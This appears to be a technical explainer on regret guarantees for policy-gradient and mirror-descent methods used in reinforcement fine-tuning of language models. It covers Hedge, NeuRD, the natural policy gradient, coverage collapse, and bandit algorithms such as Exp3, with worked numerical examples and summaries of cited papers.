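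The original setting is harder than text generation in one respect: the process never restarts, so the learner's current state depends on its earlier policies. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore also need the policy to change slowly and the effect of past states to fade quickly. Their regret per round still falls like $1/\sqrt T$, with no dependence on the number of states. A model that answers a fresh prompt each time trivially meets the condition on past states, but an agent that works for weeks in the same file system might not. They also assume that the learner knows how actions lead to new states and sees the entire reward function after each round. Text generation satisfies the first assumption, since the next prefix is the old one with a token added, but fine-tuning does not satisfy the second because it scores only sampled responses.

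For a fixed reward, Geist and colleagues prove the counterpart of the finite-regret result. They apply the KL-penalized update in every state, using the long-run value in place of the reward, and the KL terms cancel from one round to the next as they do for a single decision. Average regret falls as one over the number of rounds. The constant depends on how far ahead the learner must plan and, from a uniform starting policy, on the logarithm of the number of actions. Because the theorem bounds the average gap rather than the final one, they suggest keeping the best policy from the run instead of the last.

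The per-state update weights every state equally, while the gradient of expected reward weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. Chelu and Precup (2024) note in *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* that this weighting can make gradients vanish in rarely visited states, which is why policy mirror descent solves the states separately. For a language model, a rarely visited state could be the opening of a correct proof that the model almost never attempts.

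### Mirror descent in published training recipes

The link to existing methods predates language models. Geist and colleagues identify trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, as policy mirror descent with the KL divergence, except that TRPO caps the divergence at each step instead of penalizing it.

Among language models, the clearest cases are Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2, whose training Xu and colleagues describe as policy mirror descent. The developer samples responses from $\pi_t$, scores them, and fits the new model by regression so that the change in each response's log-probability, $\ln\pi_{t+1}(y)-\ln\pi_t(y)$, approaches the closed-form value, $\eta r_t(y)-\ln Z_t$. Moonshot replaces $\frac1\eta\ln Z_t$ with the average reward of the sampled responses, which is accurate only for small $\eta$. According to Xu and colleagues, the regression is appealing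 for engineering reasons, because large runs often train on responses from a slightly outdated policy, which PPO-style methods handle with extra corrections.

Other developers keep a conventional policy gradient and periodically reset the reference. Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's models and a recipe called ProRL as examples. The ProRL developers found that the penalty to a fixed reference could dominate the training loss and slow the policy's progress, so they added resets. The reference stays fixed between resets, and each stretch of training only approximates one step of mirror descent. Xu and colleagues call the exact step computationally infeasible for language models, because it requires computing $Z_t$, an average over all possible responses, and assigning a probability to each one separately.

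## Does the ordinary policy gradient keep the guarantee if its gradients are exact?

No, because when rewards change, the softmax policy gradient can accumulate regret in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the learner sees every reward and computes its gradients exactly. When the reward is fixed, it converges to the optimum with sublinear regret, but it may need exponentially many updates.

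Mirror descent solves each round's penalized problem, whereas a training run only takes gradient steps on it. If a developer resets the reference policy to the current policy before every gradient step, the KL penalty has no effect on the step. KL divergence is at its minimum when the two policies are the same, so its gradient is zero and the step follows the gradient of expected reward alone. The run is then the ordinary policy gradient, even though resetting at every step might seem closest to mirror descent. The penalty has an effect only if the developer takes a second step before the next reset.

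The simplest setting for studying that gradient has one prompt, a separate logit (an adjustable score) for each action, and full feedback. It has no sampling noise or neural network.

### The extra probability factor

Write $\theta(a)$ for the logit of action $a$. The softmax gives the action a probability $\pi(a)$ proportional to $e^{\theta(a)}$. Hedge multiplies that probability by $e^{\eta r_t(a)}$, which is the same as adding $\eta r_t(a)$ to the logit. Using the advantage $A_t(a)$ in place of the reward gives the same policy:

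$$\text{Hedge:}\qquad \theta_{t+1}(a)=\theta_t(a)+\eta\,A_t(a).$$

For the policy gradient we need the derivative of expected reward with respect to one logit. A small increase in $\theta(a)$ raises $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers every other probability $\pi(b)$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(a)}=\pi(a)\big(1-\pi(a)\big)r(a)-\sum_{b\neq a}\pi(a)\pi(b)\,r(b)=\pi(a)\Big[r(a)-\sum_b\pi(b)\,r(b)\Big],$$

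and the bracket is the advantage. With step size $\alpha$, the update is

$$\text{Policy gradient:}\qquad \theta_{t+1}(a)=\theta_t(a)+\alpha\,\pi_t(a)\,A_t(a).$$

The policy gradient update differs from Hedge only by the factor $\pi_t(a)$. If an action has probability 0.001 and an advantage close to 1, and both step sizes are 1, Hedge adds about 1 to its logit, which raises its probability to about 0.0027. The policy gradient adds about 0.001, which raises the probability to only about 0.001001. A larger $\alpha$ doesn't fix this, because an $\alpha$ of 1,000 would move the logit of an action at probability one half by hundreds. In practice, the factor reflects how often REINFORCE samples an action and can therefore reinforce it, which at probability 0.001 is about once in a thousand samples.

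### Matching pennies with a useless third action

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this factor breaks the regret guarantee. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The learner earns 1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ. The opponent plays a fixed sequence, with heads for the first 40% of the $T$ rounds and tails for the rest. Always playing heads earns $-0.2T$ and always playing tails earns $0.2T$, so tails is the comparator.

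In this game, Hennes and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each $T$, but the policy gradient's regret still grew roughly like $\sqrt T$, the order of the best worst-case guarantee. They then gave the learner a third action, which forfeits the round and always earns −1. No sensible player would use it, but adding it made the policy gradient's regret grow linearly. Hedge's regret stayed constant in both versions of the game.

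The contrast comes from how fast the probability $q$ of tails shrinks before the switch and recovers after it. Before the switch, the learner settles on heads and $q$ becomes small. With two actions, heads has an advantage of about $2q$ and tails has one of about −2, so each round the logit of heads rises by $2\alpha q$ and that of tails falls by $2\alpha q$. The gap widens by $4\alpha q$, so $1/q$ grows by about $4\alpha$ per round. The forfeit action lowers the average reward further and doubles the advantage of heads, so $1/q$ grows by $6\alpha$ instead. After the switch, $1/q$ falls by $4\alpha$ per round in both games.

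| Game | Growth of $1/q$ per round before the switch | Fall of $1/q$ per round after it | Rounds needed to abandon heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and tails | $4\alpha$ | $4\alpha$ | $0.4T$ |
| With the forfeit action | $6\alpha$ | $4\alpha$ | $0.6T$ |

With two actions, the learner wins for $0.4T$ rounds, loses for $0.4T$ and wins for the last $0.2T$. Its total is about $0.2T$, the same as the comparator's, and its regret is of lower order than $T$. With the forfeit action, the learner needs all $0.6T$ remaining rounds to switch actions, so it ends with about $-0.2T$ and its regret is about $0.4T$. The step size cancels out of this calculation, which fits the finding that tuning it did not help.

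Hedge also keeps playing heads for $0.4T$ rounds after the switch, until the two totals are level. Adding a third action doesn't affect those totals, but it changes the policy gradient's behaviour. With two actions and small steps, the policy gradient's probabilities also depend only on the totals. Integrating the update gives $z+\sinh z=\alpha D$, where $z$ is the log-odds of heads and $D$ is the lead of heads over tails in total reward. Hedge has $z=\eta D$. With three actions no such formula holds, and the order of the rewards matters. After $0.8T$ rounds of the game with the forfeit action, heads and tails have earned equal totals and Hedge gives them equal probability, while the policy gradient still plays heads almost all the time.

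A no-regret guarantee must cover every sequence of rewards, so this one is enough to show that the plain policy gradient is not a no-regret algorithm. The example makes Hedge look slightly better than it is, because Hennes and colleagues obtain its constant regret by choosing a large learning rate, which would do badly on rewards that alternate every round. But Hedge with the standard smaller learning rate keeps its no-regret guarantee on both sequences.

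### A one-line repair

The fix that Hennes and colleagues propose is to skip the gradient of the softmax. If a model with weights $\theta$ outputs logits $y(a;\theta)$, the two updates are

$$\text{policy gradient: }\;\alpha\sum_a A(a)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a;\theta),\qquad\text{repaired: }\;\alpha\sum_a A(a)\,\nabla_\theta\,y(a;\theta).$$

When every action has its own logit, the gradient of $y(a;\theta)$ is 1 for the logit of action $a$ and 0 for all others, so the repaired update is exactly Hedge. The method is called Neural Replicator Dynamics, or NeuRD, after a model from evolutionary game theory in which a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Because the logits can grow without limit, NeuRD ignores any update that would push a logit outside a chosen range.

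In games with several moves, a separate copy of the rule runs at each information state, which is everything a player knows when it has to act. Each copy uses the values prescribed by counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for poker that weights each situation by how likely the other players and chance are to bring it about. If every action at every information state has its own logit, the regret is at most $|S|\,\Delta\sqrt{2T\ln|A|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of the player's information states, $|A|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them, and $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs.

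Their experiments measure NashConv, the total the players could gain if each switched to a best response. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, over 100 random starting points, NeuRD's average policy kept approaching equilibrium, while the policy gradient's average policy stopped improving. They then changed the bias in the payoffs every 1,000 iterations, from 20 to 0 and back to 20. NeuRD improved in all three phases, while the policy gradient again stalled. In Leduc poker, a small two-round game with 936 information states, NeuRD got closer to equilibrium, and faster, across nine step sizes from 0.5 to 4. The two methods differed only in the factor $\pi(a)$.

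Hennes and colleagues also trained small two-layer neural networks with 128 hidden units on three games: Kuhn poker (12 information states), Leduc poker and a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel (2,124 information states). They ran each method from 40 random initializations and reversed the sign of the reward every 330,000 iterations without resetting the policy. NeuRD converged faster in all three games and ended with the lower NashConv. It was also less sensitive to the strength of the entropy regularization, which rewards randomness. They evaluated the current policy, which the entropy term helps to converge, so the results are better evidence about adapting to a changed reward than about regret. The games are also tiny compared with a language model's space of responses.

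### Why the natural policy gradient equals Hedge

The natural policy gradient is an older way to remove the extra factor. The ordinary gradient treats a change of 1 in any logit as equally large. But adding 1 to the logit of an action with probability 0.5 moves the policy by a KL divergence of 0.11 nats, while the same change at probability 0.001 moves it by only 0.001 nats. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how KL divergence grows for small changes in the logits.

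For a softmax with one logit per action, the entries are $F_{ab}=\pi(a)\big(\mathbb 1[a=b]-\pi(b)\big)$. Multiply this matrix by the vector of rewards:

$$(Fr)(a)=\pi(a)\,r(a)-\pi(a)\sum_b\pi(b)\,r(b)=\pi(a)\,A(a)=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(a)}.$$

The ordinary gradient is therefore $Fr$, and multiplying it by the inverse of $F$ gives $r$. The update then adds $\eta\,r(a)$ to the logit of each action $a$, which is Hedge. Strictly, $F$ has no inverse, because adding the same number to all logits does not change the policy. The pseudo-inverse, which is usually used instead, gives $r$ minus a constant, so the resulting policy is the same.

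The full regret analysis of multiplicative weights therefore applies to the natural policy gradient. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) extends it to tasks with several steps per episode, for reward functions that an adversary fixes in advance. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) covers any bounded sequence of action values and also analyzes the objective with an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$. If the bonus counts as part of the reward and the step size shrinks roughly like $1/(\tau t)$, regret grows only like $\ln T$. The constant in that bound contains $1/\tau$, so a weak bonus helps little.

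The Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so inverting it for a large network takes a great deal of computation. NeuRD is a compromise that takes the natural gradient through the softmax and the ordinary gradient through the rest of the network, as Hennes and colleagues prove.

### Convergence under a fixed reward

With a fixed reward, no switch can make the policy gradient fail, and any method that reaches the optimum has sublinear regret. But it isn't obvious that gradient ascent reaches it, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities but not concave in the logits. With two actions that earn 1 and 0, expected reward is an S-shaped function of the difference between their logits. The curve is as flat at the bottom, where the policy nearly always picks the wrong action, as it is at the top.

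Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that exact gradients reach the optimum anyway, and that the gap shrinks like $1/t$. The argument is short when there is a single best action $a^\star$. Its component of the gradient is $\pi(a^\star)(J^\star-J)$, so the whole gradient is at least that long:

$$\|\nabla J\|\;\ge\;\pi(a^\star)\,(J^\star-J).$$

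A flat spot is therefore either close to optimal or a place where the best action has very low probability. Next, the objective curves gently enough that an update with $\alpha=2/5$ raises $J$ by at least $\|\nabla J\|^2/5$. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap $J^\star-J(\pi_t)$ and let $c$ be the lowest probability that $a^\star$ ever has during the run. Then

$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t-\frac{c^2\delta_t^2}{5},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac1{\delta_{t+1}}\ge\frac1{\delta_t}+\frac{c^2}{5},\qquad\text{and}\qquad\delta_t\le\frac{5}{c^2t}.$$

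Adding up the gaps shows that regret grows at most like $(5/c^2)\ln T$. Mei and colleagues show that the $1/t$ rate is the best possible for this update, apart from constants. The extra factor is again the cause, because it makes a rare wrong action lose its remaining probability very slowly. Under exact multiplicative weights, the probability of wrong actions shrinks exponentially fast, so total regret under a fixed reward is finite. Mei and colleagues also prove that an entropy bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, but to a policy that keeps some probability on inferior actions.

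If the run starts from equal probabilities over $K$ actions, the best action never becomes less likely than it was at the start, so $c=1/K$ and the gap is at most $5K^2/t$. For ten actions, the constant $5K^2$ is only 500. A language model chooses among vastly more responses and does not start from equal probabilities, so $c$ can be far smaller and the bound far weaker.

### How the best action loses ground

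From other starting points, $c$ can be far below the initial probability of the best action. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the initial probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is near the optimum after 100 updates. When the first two are swapped, so that the best action starts at 0.01 and the second-best at 0.05, training takes far longer. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) reports more than 7,000 updates to escape.

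The problem starts at the first update. The average reward is 0.149, so the two good actions have similar advantages, 0.851 for the best and 0.751 for the second-best. The gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, which gives 0.0085 for the best action and 0.0376 for the second-best. Both gain on the bad action, but the second-best gains more than four times as fast and soon takes nearly all the probability. After that, the best action gains on the second-best only when it is at least four times as likely as the bad action. Until then, the bad action, though rare, lowers the average reward enough to give the second-best action a small positive advantage, which is multiplied by a probability close to 1. Under Hedge with a learning rate of 0.4, the best action would draw level with the second-best after about 40 updates, because the ratio of its probability to the second-best's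 grows by the same factor at each update.

Mei and Osband propose weighting each action's term in the gradient by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its advantage times its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, so that rare good actions keep nearly full weight while rare bad ones lose most of theirs. In the limiting case where every action with a negative advantage drops out of the gradient, they bound the time to escape by the logarithm of the initial odds against the best action and prove convergence to the optimum. These results concern fixed rewards. Mei and Osband also construct a counterexample in which the method gets stuck when different situations share parameters.

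The delays can compound when a task has many steps. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a task with at most three actions in each state, in which the learner starts from equal probabilities and has exact gradients. Let $|S|$ be the number of states and $h$ the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. To bring the average gap down to 0.07, the policy gradient needs at least

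$$\frac{c_1}{\alpha}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2h}}$$

updates, for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The main states form a chain, and each one takes at least about as long to learn as the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If the first pair took 1,000 updates, the next would take about 32,000, the one after that 5.6 million and the fourth 13 billion. The natural policy gradient needs a number of updates that grows only with the square of the horizon and, apart from logarithmic factors, not with the number of states. The construction needs many states and a long horizon, so it says nothing about choosing a single action. Whether text generation contains such chains is unknown.

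### Coverage collapse

With exact mirror descent, a good starting model largely prevents these delays, because the number of updates grows only with the logarithm of the initial coverage (the average number of samples needed to see one optimal response). Huang and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient has no comparable guarantee.

Their theorem concerns a single prompt and a target accuracy $\varepsilon$ of at most 1/64:

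| Response | Reward | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | $1-3\varepsilon$ | 1/3 |
| About $1/\varepsilon$ poor responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The initial coverage is 6. Each response has its own logit, the gradients are exact, and $\alpha$ can take any value up to 1/5. For the policy to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and stay there, training needs at least

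$$\frac{1}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{4\sqrt\varepsilon}\Big)$$

updates, with or without a KL penalty to the initial model. Without the penalty, the bound rises to $\frac{2}{315\alpha}\exp\big(\frac{1}{16\varepsilon}\big)$.

At the start, the best response and the runner-up have almost the same advantage, about one half. The runner-up is twice as likely, so its logit rises twice as fast. The poor responses hold half the probability between them, but each one is so rare that the gradient barely lowers its logit. They lose probability mainly because the runner-up's logit is rising, and the best response loses probability along with them. Coverage worsens from 6 to a value of order $e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$, but this is not visible in the learning curve because expected reward rises throughout this phase. The second phase is very slow. The policy now gives the runner-up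 nearly all the probability, the best response is better by only $3\varepsilon$, and the gradient multiplies that small advantage by the best response's tiny probability.

The KL penalty does not prevent the collapse, because the target is reachable only if the penalty is weak. Huang and colleagues show that its weight can be at most $3\varepsilon/\ln4$, which is about 0.02 for an accuracy of 0.01. A penalty that weak noticeably counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become extremely rare.

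The exponential lower bounds become large only at high accuracy. With a penalty and $\alpha=0.2$, the bound is one update at $\varepsilon=0.01$, about 680 at 0.001 and 57 billion at 0.0001. Without a penalty, it is 16 updates at 0.01 and more than $10^{25}$ at 0.001. The actual delay can be much longer than the bound. Huang and colleagues ran a variant in which the second-best response earns 0.8, there are 100 poor responses and the best response starts at 1/16. With $\alpha=1$ and a weak penalty, the policy gradient first reached an expected reward of 0.99 after 7,364 updates. Multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1 would need 24. Their approximate version of mirror descent, with the reference reset every ten gradient steps, took 520.

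### What the collapse means for regret

The theorem doesn't show that regret is linear under a fixed reward. Without a penalty, the policy in any single problem of this kind eventually reaches the optimum, and from then on its regret grows only logarithmically. But the proof also shows that every policy before the recovery is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum, which gives a lower bound on regret for runs of finite length. For a run of $T$ updates, choose $\varepsilon$ so that the plateau lasts for the whole run. Without a penalty, this gives

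$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\;>\;\frac{T}{16\,\ln(157.5\,\alpha T)}.$$

The right side grows more slowly than $T$, so it is consistent with no regret, but it grows much faster than $\sqrt T$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a million updates, regret exceeds 3,600. Hedge, started from the same policy, is guaranteed regret of at most about 950, even if an adversary changes the rewards. With this fixed reward and a learning rate of 1, its regret would be less than 3. So no bound of the form "initial coverage times $\sqrt T$" can hold for the plain policy gradient, even when the reward never changes.

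The loss per update in these examples is small, because the policy settles on a response that is nearly as good as the best. The mechanism also requires at least three levels of reward. If a checker only marks answers right or wrong, the expected reward on a prompt is the total probability of right answers. Exact gradient ascent with one logit per response and small enough steps never lowers expected reward, so coverage on that prompt cannot get worse.

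Progress can still be slow in the right-or-wrong case. If one response in a large set is right and starts at probability $p$, the policy gradient needs roughly $1/(\alpha p)$ updates to make it likely, whereas Hedge needs about $\ln(1/p)/\eta$. The policy gradient is even slower when the same probability is split among many right responses, because each logit moves in proportion to its own response's probability. If a model is right 1% of the time through 1,000 equally likely wordings, each wording has probability 0.00001, and the estimate rises to 100,000 updates at $\alpha=1$. This estimate applies only when each response has its own logit, whereas a neural network computes the probabilities of all the wordings from shared parameters.

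Something similar does occur in networks. With one logit per action, the squared length of the gradient is $\sum_a\pi(a)^2A(a)^2$, which is at most $\sum_a\pi(a)A(a)^2$, the variance of the reward. The gradient is therefore small whenever the model's likely responses all earn about the same reward, even if that reward is low. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that a language model's expected gradient for a prompt also shrinks with the standard deviation of the prompt's reward, and they obtain a similar bound for PPO.

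Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5, which are small by current standards. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the reward was low on average and barely varied, and reinforcement learning improved the reward on these prompts much less than on others. Higher learning rates and entropy bonuses did not solve the problem. A short phase of supervised training on example answers worked better, because its gradient does not vanish when the model rarely produces the right answer. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

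## What happens when rewards are seen only for sampled responses?

A learner with bandit feedback, which sees rewards only for the actions it samples, can still have no regret. But its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of actions, so the bound is useless when the actions are all possible texts. Fine-tuning instead uses the sampled policy gradient, which has proven regret bounds only for fixed rewards. Those bounds also require a learning rate that is small compared with the gap between the best action and the next best, which a developer does not know.

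### Exp3: multiplicative weights with estimated rewards

Multiplicative weights needs the reward of every action in every round. Exp3, the standard algorithm for bandit feedback, replaces the missing rewards with estimates. It is simplest to describe with losses, $\ell_t(a)=1-r_t(a)$. After sampling action $a_t$, the learner sets

$$\hat\ell_t(a)=\begin{cases}\ell_t(a)/\pi_t(a) & \text{if } a=a_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

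and runs the usual update with $-\hat\ell_t$ as the reward. Dividing by the sampling probability makes up for how rarely the learner sees each action. If an action has a loss of 0.5 and a probability of 0.01, its estimate is 50 about once in 100 rounds and 0 in the others, which averages to 0.5. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but very noisy.

The noise enters the regret proof at one step. Hoeffding's lemma assumed rewards between 0 and 1, and these estimates can be as large as $1/\pi_t(a)$. The inequality $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$, which holds for all $x\ge0$, takes its place, and the old term $\eta/8$ becomes $\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_a\pi_t(a)\hat\ell_t(a)^2$. On average, each action contributes $\pi_t(a)\cdot\pi_t(a)\cdot(\ell_t(a)/\pi_t(a))^2=\ell_t(a)^2$ to that sum, so $N$ actions contribute at most $N$. Against any fixed comparator, then,

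$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}_T]\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta NT}{2},$$

which is $\sqrt{2NT\ln N}$ at the best $\eta$. This covers changing rewards, including those of an opponent who reacts to earlier play. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds the bound is 679, compared with 107 under full feedback.

The factor $N$ makes the bound useless for texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ texts of ten tokens. Regret can never exceed $T$, and the bound stays above $T$ until $T$ passes $2N\ln N$, or about $10^{52}$ rounds. A good starting model, one near the comparator, shrinks the $\ln N$ in the first term, but every text, however improbable, still contributes its squared loss to the second.

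The choice of losses over rewards also matters. With full feedback, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. With sampled feedback it can decide whether the method works. Suppose two actions always earn 1 and 0.5, and the learner applies multiplicative weights to the estimate $r_t(a)/\pi_t(a)$ with $\eta=1$. Each draw of the worse action raises that action's logit by at least 0.5, which makes the next draw of it more likely. Starting from equal probabilities, about 24% of runs sample the worse action forever. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Small steps no more*, describe this as the failure mode of the natural policy gradient when it uses sampled rewards. Losses have the opposite effect, because each draw lowers the logit of the sampled action and gives the others a turn. (The original Exp3 used rewards, and mixed in some uniform exploration to prevent this lock-in.)

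### The sampled policy gradient

The exact policy gradient moves each logit by $\alpha\,\pi_t(a)A_t(a)$. If the learner substitutes the estimate $r_t(a)/\pi_t(a)$ for the sampled action's reward and 0 for the rest, the extra factor $\pi_t(a)$ cancels the division:

$$\theta_{t+1}(a)=\theta_t(a)+\alpha\big(\mathbb 1[a=a_t]-\pi_t(a)\big)\,r_t.$$

This is REINFORCE with one sample and one logit per action. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong et al., 2023) uses the same identity to show that the update is unbiased. With rewards between −1 and 1, no logit moves by more than $\alpha$ in a round. This stability comes from omitting the extra weight that rare actions need. For example, if the learner samples an action that has probability 0.001 and earns 1, that action's logit rises by about $\alpha$. Multiplicative weights with the reward-based estimate would raise it by $1000\,\eta$.

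The regret results for this update assume that each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution. The best action is the one with the highest mean reward, and the gap $\Delta$ is the difference between that mean and the next highest.

### A threshold for the learning rate

For two actions the theory is nearly complete. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, let $p_t$ be the probability of the better action and split the expected loss per round into two parts:

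$$\Delta(1-p_t)=\Delta\,p_t(1-p_t)+\Delta(1-p_t)^2.$$

The better action's logit rises by $\alpha\Delta p_t(1-p_t)$ per round on average. The sum of $\Delta p_t(1-p_t)$ over the run therefore equals the final expected logit divided by $\alpha$. Logits grow logarithmically, so this post-convergence regret is of order $\ln T$ at any constant learning rate. The other term, $\Delta(1-p_t)^2$, is the failure regret, which builds up mainly while the better action has a low probability.

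To bound the failure regret, follow the odds of the worse action, $(1-p_t)/p_t$. Each update changes them on average by at most

$$-2\alpha(1-p_t)^2\,(\Delta-\alpha C),$$

where $C$ is slightly above 1 for small $\alpha$. The gap pulls the odds down. Noise pushes them up, because the odds are exponential in the logits and an unlucky step raises them by more than an equally large lucky step lowers them. If $\alpha C<\Delta$, the gap wins. The odds start at 1 and can't go below 0, so the expected sum of $(1-p_t)^2$ is at most $1/(2\alpha(\Delta-\alpha C))$ however long the run lasts. Altogether,

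$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}_T]\;\le\;\frac{\ln(1+4\alpha\Delta T)}{2\alpha}+\frac{\Delta}{2\alpha(\Delta-\alpha C)}.$$

With $\Delta=0.1$, $\alpha=0.05$ and 20,000 rounds, this is about 81. Choosing at random would lose 1,000.

When the learning rate is above the threshold, a streak of unlucky rewards can make the learner all but stop sampling the better action. Suppose that the better action gives a reward of 1 or −1 with mean $\Delta$ and the other always gives 0. When the better action is already rare, each draw of it shifts the log-odds by about $2\alpha$ times its reward. If its rewards average $-\Delta$ for about $\ln T/(2\alpha\Delta)$ draws, its probability falls to around $1/T$, and the learner may well never sample it again. For small $\Delta$, the probability of such a streak shrinks by a factor of roughly $e^{-2\Delta^2}$ with each draw, so a streak of that length has probability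 of roughly $T^{-\Delta/\alpha}$. Each run where this happens has regret of about $\Delta T$, so expected regret is of order $T^{1-\Delta/\alpha}$. Baudry and colleagues prove a lower bound of essentially this order for learning rates above the threshold.

They also simulated 10,000 runs with $\Delta=0.1$ and counted those that did worse than random choice:

| Learning rate | Predicted growth of regret | Worse than random after 5,000 rounds | After 20,000 rounds |
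|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $\ln T$ | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | near the threshold | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | about $\sqrt T$ | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | about $T^{4/5}$ | 19.9% | 15.5% |

Averaging over runs hides this pattern. In a second experiment with ten actions, most runs either converged or stayed stuck, and few ended in between.

If the gap is unknown, the learner can set $\alpha=\sqrt{\ln T/T}$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ for two actions whatever the gap. When the gap is well above $\alpha$, the earlier bound applies and is about $\ln T/\alpha=\sqrt{T\ln T}$. When the gap is smaller than about $2\alpha$, even playing the worse action every time loses only about $2\alpha T$ in total. The $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ rate is close to Exp3's $\sqrt T$ rate for two actions, but it holds only if the reward distributions stay fixed.

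### More than two actions

Baudry and colleagues prove that, with $N$ actions, the learning rate must shrink at least as fast as $1/N$ to keep regret logarithmic on every problem with a given gap. The update to the best action's logit does not depend on how many other actions share the remaining probability, so the learning rate must be low enough to leave time to test them all. They conjecture a threshold near $2\Delta/N$, but prove logarithmic regret for learning rates of about that size only when all inferior actions are equally bad.

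*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) gives an example in which policy gradient has regret linear in $T$, the number of rounds. The runner-up is worse than the best action by a small $\Delta$, and the remaining actions are worse by 1. If the number of actions is at least a constant times $\ln(T/\Delta)$ and the learning rate is above a constant times $\Delta^2$, expected regret is of order $\Delta T$. The proof uses a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm, and simulations of the ordinary version with $\Delta=0.002$ behave the same way.

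As under exact gradients, whichever good action is ahead gains probability faster while the poor actions still hold much of it. But with sampled responses, noise can put the second-best action ahead even if it didn't start there. Lattimore says the dynamics "picks a winner" at random. By the time the poor actions have disappeared, one good action has nearly all the probability. If it is the second-best action, the best action may not recover within the run.

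A rough calculation shows where $\Delta^2$ comes from. Early in the run, the best action's lead over the runner-up is approximately normal, with mean $2\Delta(e^{s/2}-1)$ and variance $\alpha(e^{s}-1)$, where $s$ measures how far the two good actions have risen together. The mean and standard deviation both soon grow like $e^{s/2}$, so their ratio settles at $2\Delta/\sqrt\alpha$ and waiting longer doesn't improve the best action's odds. With $\Delta=0.01$, the runner-up wins about 42% of the time when $\alpha=0.01$ (a ratio of 0.2) and about 2% of the time when $\alpha=0.0001$ (a ratio of 2).

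A learning rate that small does give logarithmic regret. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves a regret bound of order $N\ln N\ln T/\alpha$ for the ordinary discrete algorithm when $\alpha$ is at most $\Delta^2/(120\,\Delta_{\max}\ln(NT))$, where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap. But for ten actions, gaps from 0.01 to 1 and a million rounds, the largest permitted rate is about $5\times10^{-8}$. No logit could then move by more than 0.05 during the run, so the bound is uninformative until $T$ is far larger.

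A further result, from July 2026, appears to relax this. In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jia and Ouyang (2026) prove logarithmic regret in the continuous-time model at any learning rate below $2\Delta/N$ (for noise of variance 1), the threshold that Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. They obtain a similar result for the discrete algorithm with a somewhat smaller rate. However, the bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of actions. For ten actions with gaps between 0.1 and 1 and a rate at half the threshold, the constant is about $4\times10^{14}$. The result is therefore consistent with Lattimore's example, in which regret is linear only while $T$ is at most exponential in the number of actions and can grow logarithmically after that.

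Fine-tuning differs from these models in two helpful ways. First, each update averages many samples. Averaging $G$ independent samples divides the variance by $G$, which should relax the two-action condition from $\alpha<\Delta$ to roughly $\alpha<G\Delta$. Second, the rewards often come from a checker that always gives the same response the same reward. This removes the noise in the rewards, but the learner still samples responses at random, and in Lattimore's example that randomness could be enough to give one good action an early lead. The number of actions is the bigger obstacle, because a rate of $2\Delta/N$ is zero for practical purposes if $N$ is the number of possible texts.

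### Why every constant rate still converges

*Small steps no more* proves that the sampled policy gradient converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, however large, if no two actions have the same mean reward. This appears to contradict the lower bounds.

The proof first shows that a run can't sample one action forever. If it did, each draw would change that action's logit by $\alpha(1-\pi_t(a))r_t$, which shrinks as $\pi_t(a)$ approaches 1, so the total probability of the other actions would fall no faster than about $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over all rounds is infinite, so with probability 1 the run samples other actions infinitely often. With multiplicative weights on estimated rewards, the same probability falls exponentially and its sum is finite, which is why a quarter of runs in the earlier example never escape. A longer argument then rules out a run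 that alternates forever among inferior actions.

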